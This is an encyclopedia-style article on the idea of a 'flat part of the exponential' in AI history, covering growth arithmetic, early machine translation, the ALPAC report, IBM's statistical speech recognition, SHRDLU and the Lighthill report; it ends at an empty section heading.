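# The "Flat Part of the Exponential" in the History of AI Research

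## What "the flat part of the exponential" means

The "flat part of the exponential" is an informal name for the early years of exponential growth, when a quantity keeps doubling but is still too small for most people to notice or use. People who expect rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) apply the phrase to the field's history. They see the decades when AI research produced demonstrations but few products as the start of the same curve that later led to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022. In their view, slow progress in those decades did not mean that the work was failing.

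Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, often talks this way. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a June interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, he described his whole career as a "smooth exponential" on which nothing happens for a long time, then a few small things happen, "and then zoom, it goes crazy". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, quotes a similar remark he made at Davos that January. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described the curve differently in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

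The phrase has no known author, and the idea is older than either man's use of it. The writers Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler called the same stretch the "deceptive phase" of exponential growth. OpenExO's *The Curve of the Modern World* explains their term with a number that doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08 but still looks like zero.

It is not always clear what is supposed to be growing, and a company's sales can follow a quite different curve from a program's abilities. Amodei told Chang he had been watching a graph of Anthropic's revenue and valuation against those of other AI companies. In a January 2026 essay, quoted by Glenn Lockwood, he instead described growth in ability, writing that behind the swings in public mood there had been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities".

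### The arithmetic

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period, so that the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The length of that interval is the doubling time. If x0 is the starting value and d the doubling time, the quantity after a time t is

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Now pick some threshold that the quantity will one day reach. One doubling before that day it stands at half the threshold, two doublings before at a quarter, and k doublings before at 2^(−k) of it. Suppose that the quantity doubles every year and reaches the threshold in year 20:

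| Year | Doublings left | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 5 | 3% |
| 17 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 19 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 100% |

By year 10 the quantity has grown a thousandfold, but it is still only a thousandth of the amount needed. After 17 of the 20 years, it has reached only an eighth of that amount.

Amodei made the same calculation on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that if something doubles every six months, then two years before it happens it looks only one-sixteenth of the way there. The fraction is correct because two years contain four doublings. Anthropic's revenue was then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months.

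The predicted date depends mostly on the doubling time. If the threshold is ten times higher than expected, a quantity that doubles yearly reaches it only 3.3 years late, because ten is about 2^3.3. But if the doubling time is eighteen months instead of twelve, twenty doublings take thirty years instead of twenty. Exponential growth can also be very slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

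Amodei added on the podcast that people are bad at making sense of exponentials, and experiments support this. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of five days in March 2020. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and overall they understated the virus's growth by 45.7%. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that people are also overconfident in such judgements. So an observer on the early part of an exponential will probably underestimate the growth to come. But the experiments used a quantity that was known to be growing fast, and they don't show whether AI was such a quantity.

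### Where the flatness comes from

An exponential curve has no flat part of its own. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d

which is a straight line with the same slope, 1/d, in every year. The step from year 3 to year 4 is a doubling, exactly like the step from year 19 to year 20. The flatness appears on an ordinary chart because the vertical axis has to make room for the latest and largest value, and this squashes everything earlier against the bottom. Extend the chart by five years and the stretch that used to look steep joins the flat part.

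Readers of Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book that extrapolated exponential trends in computing to machines more intelligent than people, noticed at once that the "knee", the bend where such a curve seems to take off, has no fixed position. amitp (2005), in *singularity is near*, quotes a comment by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the knee always seems to lie in the recent past and "history before that seemed pretty flat", but that if the curve is plotted again five years later, the knee will have moved five years too. Kevin Kelly made a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, writing that an observer at any date on an exponential will conclude that the takeoff is "just about now". The physicist Theodore Modis, a harsher critic of Kurzweil, wrote in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the knee also depends on the choice of scale,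 because stretching or shrinking the vertical axis moves it along the curve.

Every past year of every exponential is flat in this sense, so the phrase would be empty if it meant nothing more. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, accepted Kelly's mathematical point but turned to the consequences of growth. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 connected machines to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million machines to 80 million, and the effects reached nearly everyone. Both increases were eightfold, so they look identical on a logarithmic chart.

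The flat part has meaning only relative to a usefulness threshold, the level of performance below which a system has almost no practical value for a given job. A speech recogniser that gets one word in ten wrong might be good enough for a telephone menu but useless for a court transcript, so a single curve can cross several thresholds, years apart. People also tend to learn where a threshold is only after they have crossed it. A researcher who believes in year 10 that the work is on the flat part is guessing both the rate of growth and the distance left to the threshold.

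### Other histories that look the same from inside

Growth that will level off can look just like growth that won't. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out exponential, then slows and flattens under a ceiling. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, uses the standard example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply until most people have caught the disease and few remain to infect. The simplest such curve is the logistic,

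X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t0)))

where M is the ceiling, t0 the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is practically a plain exponential. By the time the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential stands higher by a factor of 1 + p/(1 − p). Modis takes a gap of 15% as the point where nobody could confuse the two, and that comes at about 13% of the ceiling. Real data can hide the difference for longer. He found that an exponential fits the cumulative oil production of the United States about as well as an S-curve does for the whole period from 1859 to 1951.

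If the method in the worked example has a ceiling at half the usefulness threshold, it never becomes useful. Its results still follow the table closely for about sixteen years, until it reaches about 6.5% of the threshold, and only then fall visibly behind. For most of the slow period, its researchers would have the same charts as researchers whose method was going to succeed.

According to Modis, Kurzweil responds to the ceiling by arguing that a new S-curve takes over whenever an old one saturates, so the series as a whole keeps rising. Modis replies that the series has a ceiling too. Neither principle establishes when growth will slow. Amodei acknowledged on the podcast that the exponential "could still peter out".

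A long quiet period can also end in a sudden jump. Some methods work well only once they have a complement, something outside the method such as computing power, data or reorganized work. Dario Amodei gave an example in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-1 on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction, and the model generalized poorly to other kinds of text. Generalization began with GPT-2, for which OpenAI collected a broad range of web pages. While a complement is missing, the trend in a method's results is a poor guide to when it will succeed, and progress on the complement is a better one. The jump can also come from steady exponential growth in the complement. By Princeton CITP's figures, computing capacity doubled every eighteen months for roughly fifty years, and growth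 like that can produce a sudden result in a field that had lacked enough computing power.

Some lines of work never pay off, because their ceiling is low, a complement they need never arrives, or a better method appears elsewhere. Modis borrows the term "infant mortality" for growth that stops before a tenth of its potential, like a seedling eaten by a rabbit. These cases are easy to forget because interviewers mostly ask about the flat part when talking to people whose work got past it. Amodei told Patel that "anything that actually happened looks inevitable in retrospect". He meant this as a warning to future historians of AI, but it also applies to his own memory of a smooth curve.

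### Progress, deployment and funding

A slow period in AI can mean that systems were improving slowly, that few people used them, or that funding had run out. Accounts of the flat part often conflate these meanings, although each one needs different evidence.

Researchers mostly measure technical progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare systems. Amodei said in the 2025 podcast that the best scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems, had risen from about 3% to between 72% and 80% in eighteen months. Such a score cannot exceed 100%, so its curve would eventually have to flatten even if whatever the score measures kept improving exponentially.

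Deployment, the routine use of a system outside the laboratory by people who did not build it, can trail progress by a long way. Amodei described two exponentials to Patel, a fast one in what the models can do and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. He said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes little effort to set up, yet a large food company will adopt it many months after a startup does because lawyers and security staff must approve it first. Patel suspected that people blame slow adoption when the real trouble is that the model can't do the job. He argued that an AI system ought to be easier to take on than a person, since it can read a company's files in minutes and needs no job interview, and companies hire people all the time. If he is right, a lack of users is evidence about the technology itself, whereas on Amodei's account it may only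 reflect how companies work.

Even wide use of AI may not bring much benefit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed in 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and that these companies were shipping software somewhat faster, but that the gains for users remained unclear.

An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI and interest in it. The term dates from a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, and historians usually place the two main winters at roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. The field has long had rival approaches, and the cuts did not affect them equally. Symbolic AI uses hand-written rules and logic that operate on symbols. For example, a programmer might write a rule that a patient with certain signs probably has a certain infection. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of the connections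 from examples. Neural network researchers struggled to find major funding through the 1970s and early 1980s, but they kept producing theory.

The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that the first AI winter extended beyond the big laboratories. He found that SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, during the supposed winter, it had about 3,500. Membership measures how many people cared about the subject, and is weak evidence of whether their programs were getting better.

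## Machine translation and speech recognition, 1954 to the present

The US government cut most of its funding for machine translation after 1966, eight years before the usual starting date of the first AI winter. By then, researchers had spent twelve years failing to live up to a demonstration that IBM and Georgetown University gave in New York on 7 January 1954.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

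In January 1954, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech". The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reconstructs how the program worked. The program's dictionary held only 250 items, counting stems and endings separately, with at most two English equivalents for each. Six rules determined which equivalent to use and the order of the words.

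The rules worked by matching code numbers attached to the dictionary entries. The stem *ugl-*, for instance, could mean "coal" or "angle", so its code made the program check the ending that came next. The program printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. Another rule swapped two neighbouring words, which turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

Leon Dostert, who had founded Georgetown's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin prepared more than 60 sentences. Most were about organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil". About 20 covered law, politics and other general subjects, and newspapers mostly quoted those. Garvin avoided much of the difficulty by storing whole verbs such as "is determined" as single entries and choosing few sentences that needed "the", which Russian lacks. No sentence was a question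 or contained a negative. Hutchins concludes that the rules did translate the chemistry sentences and could have handled others built on the same patterns. The codes for the general sentences applied to little beyond the demonstration.

Newspapers reported that Dostert expected machines to translate in important fields, for several languages, in "five, perhaps three, years". One reported him as saying that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration did not support these forecasts, because it used sentences chosen to suit the program and so did not show what share of ordinary Russian the program could translate. A more careful commentator, Neil Macdonald, compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. Even that comparison was generous, because the Georgetown group gave up the 1954 coding scheme within months of starting full-scale work in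 1956, so the demonstration was not the early, flat part of a curve that later rose.

### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Bar-Hillel argued that machines would not match a qualified translator in the foreseeable future. In his example, a boy named Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure because everyone knows roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are, but no dictionary or grammar contains that information.

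Many researchers believed that a program could settle such cases by taking in more of the surrounding text. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested this in a 1949 memorandum that helped start the field. Bar-Hillel replied that more context helps only a reader who already knows about the world. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge too, he answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know too many facts to list. Someone who knows a room has exactly eight chairs also knows it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. He accepted that a machine might infer such facts, but nobody had a serious proposal for how.

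Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers kept thinking they were close. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three candidates for each of the other four. Only 81 renderings remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities and the job looks nearly finished. Bar-Hillel expected the last few words to take many times the effort of all the others. If he was right, a chart of ambiguities removed would have climbed steeply and then stalled, which is the reverse of a flat part followed by a takeoff.

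In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or "imaginable" program could determine that "pen" means a playpen in the sentence "The box was in the pen." For decades nobody built a program that could, but he was wrong about imaginable programs, because present-day language models normally choose the playpen. They learned enough about boxes and pens from huge amounts of text, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia he thought a program would need.

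### The ALPAC report

Bar-Hillel recommended that machines produce drafts for people to correct. Whether that was worth doing depended on what human translators cost. In 1963 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which had paid for most of the research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to study the question.

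Much of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is about human translators, and the committee found plenty of them. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words. Outside contractors cost $33 per 1,000 Russian words, staff translators cost $40, and the Air Force's machine system, with people correcting the output, cost $36. The machine system took 109 days to deliver an average document. Contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words, so they were faster on anything shorter than about 34,000 words.

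To judge quality, the committee relied partly on a study by the American Institutes for Research. Its readers worked from the same Russian documents in human translation, in raw machine output and in machine output that an editor had corrected. The differences from human translation were:

| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
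| Physics, edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The raw output was clearly worse, but it was far from worthless. But good human translation was cheap and plentiful, so machine output had to meet a high standard to be useful. The committee also printed four systems' translations of a passage on space biology. Two of them listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because Russian *luk* means both, and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets".

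The committee concluded that nobody had achieved unedited machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It added that the 1954 sentences read better than the new samples. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw, since the old program handled only sentences prepared for it, while the new ones had to translate text they had not been prepared for. Two of the four new systems were also still experimental. Hutchins also disputes the committee's often-repeated figure of $20 million in government spending over ten years. Excluding money for computer equipment and unrelated work, he gets about $12–13 million.

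The report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years, just as the Lighthill report of 1973 later damaged AI research in Britain. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. But some of the decline came before the report. The Georgetown project had received no money since 1963, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975.

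ALPAC was right about the near future but less accurate about which research would pay off. The committee wanted the National Science Foundation to spend $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and saw little practical reason to work on machine translation. The blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* (2008) argues that this got the future "exactly wrong". By then few linguists used computers and large collections of text, while machine translation was arguably advancing faster than any other part of language processing.

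### Speech recognition before statistics

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech recognition. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), he called for a halt to all research on it and described the field as an "artful deceit". He thought a machine would need a native speaker's command of the language before it could recognize what was said, which was Bar-Hillel's argument applied to speech.

Speech recognition had produced little by the 1960s. In 1961 IBM demonstrated Shoebox, a machine that recognised the ten digits and six command words, according to IBM's *Speech recognition*. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* judges that Shoebox did much the same as Audrey, which Bell Laboratories had built in 1952. *Machine recognition of human language*, a survey from the 1960s, noted that no machine could handle continuous speech, in which words run together, and expected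 none to do so before the decade ended.

The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) also believed that speech recognition needed knowledge, but it paid researchers to supply that knowledge through its Speech Understanding Research program, which ran from 1971 to 1976. A study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell had listed six levels of knowledge, from the raw acoustics up to meaning. Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay system put different kinds of knowledge in separate modules that exchanged guesses. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) contrasts Hearsay with two other Carnegie Mellon systems, Dragon and Harpy, which combined all the knowledge in one large search for the best sentence.

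Harpy recognised 1,011 words, meeting the program's goal of 1,000, according to Soniox's *A brief history of speech recognition*, but it needed expensive hardware and accepted only sentences from a restricted grammar. Jelinek (2009) remarks drily in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that ARPA declared success because the project "met its goals". He thought the best of the systems was clearly Dragon, which used probabilities, as his own group at IBM was doing.

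### The IBM method

Frederick Jelinek took charge of IBM's speech research in 1972. Like several of his colleagues, he came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. They imagined the speaker's words entering a noisy channel and coming out as sound, from which the recogniser had to infer the words.

The best guess is the string of words w that is most probable given the sound. Nobody can estimate that probability directly, because every recording is different. Bayes' rule turns it around:

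P(w|sound) = P(sound|w) · P(w) / P(sound)

The denominator is the same for every candidate w, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable. The recogniser only has to find the w that maximises P(sound|w) · P(w). The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that someone saying w would make this sound. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say w.

Suppose a manager dictates "write the letter" and mumbles. With invented numbers, the sums might look like this:

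| Candidate w | P(sound given w) | P(w) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ride the ladder | 0.0006 | 0.000001 | 0.0000000006 |
| write the letter | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.00000002 |

People dictating office mail are fifty times more likely to say "write the letter" than "ride the ladder". The sound alone favours "ride the ladder" by a factor of about 1.5, so "write the letter" is about 33 times more likely overall.

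For the acoustic model, the IBM group cut the sound into slices a hundredth of a second long and gave each slice one of 200 labels. Each word had a hidden Markov model, a chain of states with probabilities for producing each label and for moving from one state to another. Because the chain can stay in a state for a shorter or longer time, it allows for fast and slow speakers.

For the language model they counted words. They estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. If "write the" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "letter" follows 30 times, then the estimate for "letter" is 30/200, or 0.15. Multiplying such estimates along the sentence gives P(w). The trouble is that a three-word sequence missing from the collection gets a probability of zero, and the recogniser could then never produce it, however clear the sound. So the group mixed three frequencies:

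P(word) = λ3 · f(word after the last two) + λ2 · f(word after the last one) + λ1 · f(word)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the collection, "ladder" never follows "write the", but it makes up 0.1% of the words after "the" and 0.01% of all words. Its probability is then 0 + 0.0003 + 0.00001, or 0.00031, which is small but keeps it as a possible choice.

The last step is the search. With a 5,000-word vocabulary there are about 10^37 possible ten-word strings, so the recogniser can't score them all. IBM used a shortcut that did not always find the best string.

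The group began with artificial sentences, as Dostert and Garvin had. A small grammar generated nonsense such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", and people read it aloud in a soundproof room. But the researchers also calculated how easy this was using their measure, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser has to choose from at each point. For this grammar it was about 7. Around 1978 they moved on to real office correspondence.

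Work on real English required machine-readable text, which was scarce. Brown and Mercer (2013) recall in *Oh, yes, everything's right on schedule, Fred* that they tried IBM manuals, then Voice of America broadcasts, then children's books that they paid typists to copy. All of these used too many different words for a target vocabulary of 1,000. They finally got 1.5 million words of suitable sentences from laser patents. Their largest collection, about 100 million words, came from depositions in the US government's antitrust case against IBM. The company had hired hundreds of keypunch operators to type them up.

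By 1984 the group had a dictation system, Tangora, with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Each user had to train it on their own voice and pause between words. The historian Thomas Haigh, citing a 2017 dissertation by the media scholar Xiaochang Li, writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. IBM's own accounts contradict this. *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription*, the group's 1984 conference abstract, reports that the system ran in real time and typically got more than 94% of words right. Jelinek recalls that he promised his managers essentially real-time performance by that year and delivered it. The overnight figure may belong to an earlier stage of the work.

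### Translation by the same formula

In 1987 Jelinek's group tried the method on translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E that maximizes P(F|E) · P(E). P(F|E) is the probability that F is the French for E, and estimating it takes a large body of text in both languages. P(E) again comes from the language model. IBM already had the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were kept in English and French. Brown and Mercer describe lining up the sentences by length and then counting which French words tended to appear opposite which English ones. They did this during one of Jelinek's summer holidays and assured him by telephone that their official work was on schedule.

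A reviewer for a leading conference rejected their first results in 1988. The reviewer wrote that everyone had known since 1950 that the statistical approach was a mistake, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". According to Haigh, similar statistical methods displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research within about five years. Commercial services such as Google Translate later used these methods.

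None of this resolved Bar-Hillel's objection. A language model that uses only the two preceding words has just "in the" as context for "pen". Statistical translation became useful because many people wanted only the gist of a web page and would accept mistakes that no publisher would print.

### Neural networks and the Switchboard test

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Huang and colleagues chart the results of the US government's evaluations from 1988. As systems improved, the evaluators moved on to harder material, from people reading aloud to news broadcasts and then to telephone conversations. The error rate could therefore jump from one test to the next even as the technology improved, so only results on the same test show a fair trend.

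The best-known test of conversational speech recognition is Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls between strangers. Error rates on it fell in the 1990s and then levelled off in the 2000s. Before 2010 the leading systems still combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures, which describe each speech sound statistically. Researchers kept refining this combination, but the gains became smaller.

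In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto began a summer project at Microsoft with two graduate students. They replaced the old description of sounds with a neural network trained on recorded speech. Haigh quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that within months the group matched a system a large company had worked on for more than a decade. By 2012 neural networks had significantly cut errors on Switchboard. At first they replaced only the acoustic half of IBM's formula, so researchers could keep the hidden Markov models and much of what else they had built since the 1970s.

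In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system and the professional transcribers they tested each got about 6% of the words in Switchboard wrong. The next year, IBM researchers measured the human error rate again with more careful transcribers and got about 5%. Microsoft soon reported that its system had reached that rate. Matching people on Switchboard did not mean that a system could match them in a noisy kitchen or with an unfamiliar accent.

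Translation changed at about the same time. In late 2016, Google began replacing its phrase-by-phrase statistical system with neural networks that processed a whole sentence at once. Work on neural translation also produced the attention mechanism, which lets a network draw on the most relevant words wherever they appear. This mechanism later became central to language models.

In 2026 both technologies are in everyday use. Phones transcribe speech as people talk, and general-purpose language models translate, often well enough that people use the result unedited. Results are still worse for languages with little written text, and a person usually checks the output where a mistake could do serious harm, as in a contract or a medical record.

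### Slow progress and missing users

Speech recognition from 1972 to the late 1990s comes closest to the flat part of an exponential. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) reports that Tangora's vocabulary grew from 5,000 words in 1984 to 20,000 in 1987. By then it was built around a personal computer with added signal processors, but hardly anyone outside IBM dictated letters to it. Less capable machines were already in daily use. Baker (1987) describes textile inspectors at Burlington Industries who had been calling out defects to speech recognisers every day since 1984, using two vocabularies of 38 and 24 words. An inspector watching moving cloth needs free hands and very few words, so the job required a much less capable recogniser than dictation did.

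The main obstacle to dictation was the lack of cheap computing. In 1976 Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon predicted a $20,000 system for connected speech within ten years. It took longer but cost far less. Dragon Systems, founded by veterans of the Carnegie Mellon and IBM work, spent fifteen years developing the dictation program NaturallySpeaking. The company's rule was to make the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, and by the end of the 1990s those were fast enough for continuous speech.

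By Brown and Mercer's figures, the price of computing fell 35–40% a year throughout the period, so a dollar bought between 175 and 460 times as much computing in 1984 as in 1972. This is exponential growth in a resource that speech recognition uses. The evidence that recognition itself improved exponentially is much weaker, because the charted evaluations begin only in 1988 and a larger vocabulary does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

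In the 2000s the pattern reversed, and speech recognition gained users while its researchers were stuck. Automated telephone menus spread and dictation software sold, but error rates on conversation barely fell. Apple put its Siri assistant on the iPhone in 2011, when neural networks were only starting to replace the older methods.

Early machine translation was held back mainly by slow technical progress rather than a lack of users. The Air Force was already putting documents through its system, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and the Euratom laboratories in Italy had both installed Georgetown's. The quiet decades after ALPAC are harder to classify. Weaver had raised a statistical approach in 1949, but it needed millions of sentences stored on a computer in two languages, and money for translation research would not have produced them. The Canadian parliament produced them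 for its own reasons, and IBM heard about them only because one of its scientists, John Cocke, started talking to the man next to him on a plane.

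## Symbolic AI from the 1960s to the collapse of expert systems

While Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM worked with word counts, most people who called themselves AI researchers wrote rules. Their approach, symbolic AI, led the field from the 1960s to the 1980s. Factories at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using a symbolic AI program in January 1980. An industry soon grew up around similar programs, but it was collapsing by the end of the decade.

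### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Early symbolic programs solved problems by search. A programmer describes a starting state, a goal and the permitted moves. The program tries every move from the start, then every move from each state it has reached, until it reaches the goal. The method works for a logical proof, a puzzle or a route through a city, as long as somebody can write down the moves.

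The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With b choices at each of n steps, there are b^n sequences, so ten choices at each of 20 steps give 10^20. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

Faster computers help little, because the number of steps a search can look ahead grows only linearly when computing power grows exponentially. With ten choices at each step, a machine ten times as fast can look only one step further in the same time. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so if computing power doubles every eighteen months, the program gains one step every five years. Going from 12 steps to 20 would take forty years.

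Removing choices helps far more. If a rule of thumb cuts the ten choices to two, 20 steps give only about a million paths, and the same computer checks them in a thousandth of a second. Such a rule is called a heuristic, and in symbolic AI it nearly always came from a person who knew the problem well. Theory offered no fast general method to use instead. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge recalled that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning all seemed to be "NP-complete (or worse)" (quoted in Thomas Haigh, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Communications of the ACM). No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

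### SHRDLU's table of blocks

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Marvin Minsky's students limited the combinatorial explosion by working on microworlds, simulated settings with very little in them. The best-known microworld program was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 doctoral thesis. It simulated a robot arm that could stack coloured blocks and pyramids on a table. Users typed commands and questions in English, and SHRDLU typed replies. In the sample conversation that Winograd published, the program worked out what pronouns referred to, asked about ambiguous requests and answered questions about its own earlier moves. It could also say whether anything on the table was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than the object supporting it.

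Winograd wrote a separate routine for each verb, and the routines could check the state of the simulated table. The command "put the pyramid on the block in the box" may refer to a pyramid that is now on a block, or to a block that is now in the box. If there is only one block, and it is already in the box with nothing on top, only the second reading makes sense. Bar-Hillel's objection about the box in the pen did not apply to SHRDLU, because the facts about its table fit in a list.

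The size of the world mattered just as much for planning. With five blocks, each of which can go on the table or on one of the other four, there are at most 25 moves and about 16,000 sequences of three moves. A room with a hundred movable objects would allow up to 10,000 moves and a trillion sequences of three.

Textbooks reprinted parts of SHRDLU's conversation for decades. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Winograd later said that the dialogue followed a careful script and that SHRDLU never worked reliably, even within the blocks world. The Georgetown translation demonstration of 1954 had the same weakness, because in both cases the people who wrote the program also chose its inputs. Winograd left AI to study how people use software.

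### The Lighthill report

SHRDLU was new when James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He finished in July 1972, and the council published his survey with several replies the next year as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. A stood for advanced automation, meaning programs that take over a particular job such as reading print, translating or assembling products. C stood for computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build models of the brain or mind and compare them with experiments. B stood for both "bridge", because it lay between the other two, and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitate human abilities in a toy setting without doing useful work, and SHRDLU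 was the best of them.

He found "respectable" achievements in automation and brain modelling, though far smaller than people had promised. Automation also had to compete with ordinary engineering, which was doing well. A British firm had built an automatic landing system for aircraft out of conventional control technology, and the regulator had demanded evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. He was scathing about robot building, and wrote that a general-purpose problem solver "seems as remote as ever".

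His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that in theorem proving it quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. The programs that did work contained a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow problem. Dendral, for example, inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Winograd's thesis impressed him, and he added a postscript about it. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the explosion to defeat attempts to extend the method to a much wider world.

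Some of Lighthill's report has held up better than the rest. He reported a general view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a broad system able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge, which proved correct. But he also thought that programs could learn to recognise words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Twelve years later, IBM's Tangora could transcribe dictation with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Lighthill had assumed that the knowledge needed to narrow a search had to come from human experts, but IBM's recogniser got much of it by counting words in old documents.

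#### Why the council asked for it

The council said it wanted an outsider's opinion because it was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. Researchers at Edinburgh, the largest British centre, were also pressing for an expensive American computer. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer, although the report was supposed to be independent. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes the steer as quite strong.

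Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar quotes a 1982 letter that makes this plausible, in which Lighthill told the council's successor that the atmosphere after his report had let AI at Edinburgh proceed "very satisfactorily while Michie moved to the sidelines". The letter shows that Lighthill was pleased with the outcome, but he wrote it ten years later, so it is weaker evidence of what the council intended in 1971.

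Agar also finds a reason in Lighthill's career. Lighthill had always held that the best research stays close to practical problems, and robot building was the only category with no practical problem attached. Michie may have supplied the scheme that Lighthill used against him. In a 1960s report for the same council, Michie had drawn computing research as a dumbbell, with automation at one end and brain research at the other, joined by a bridge marked with a question mark.

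#### Replies and effects

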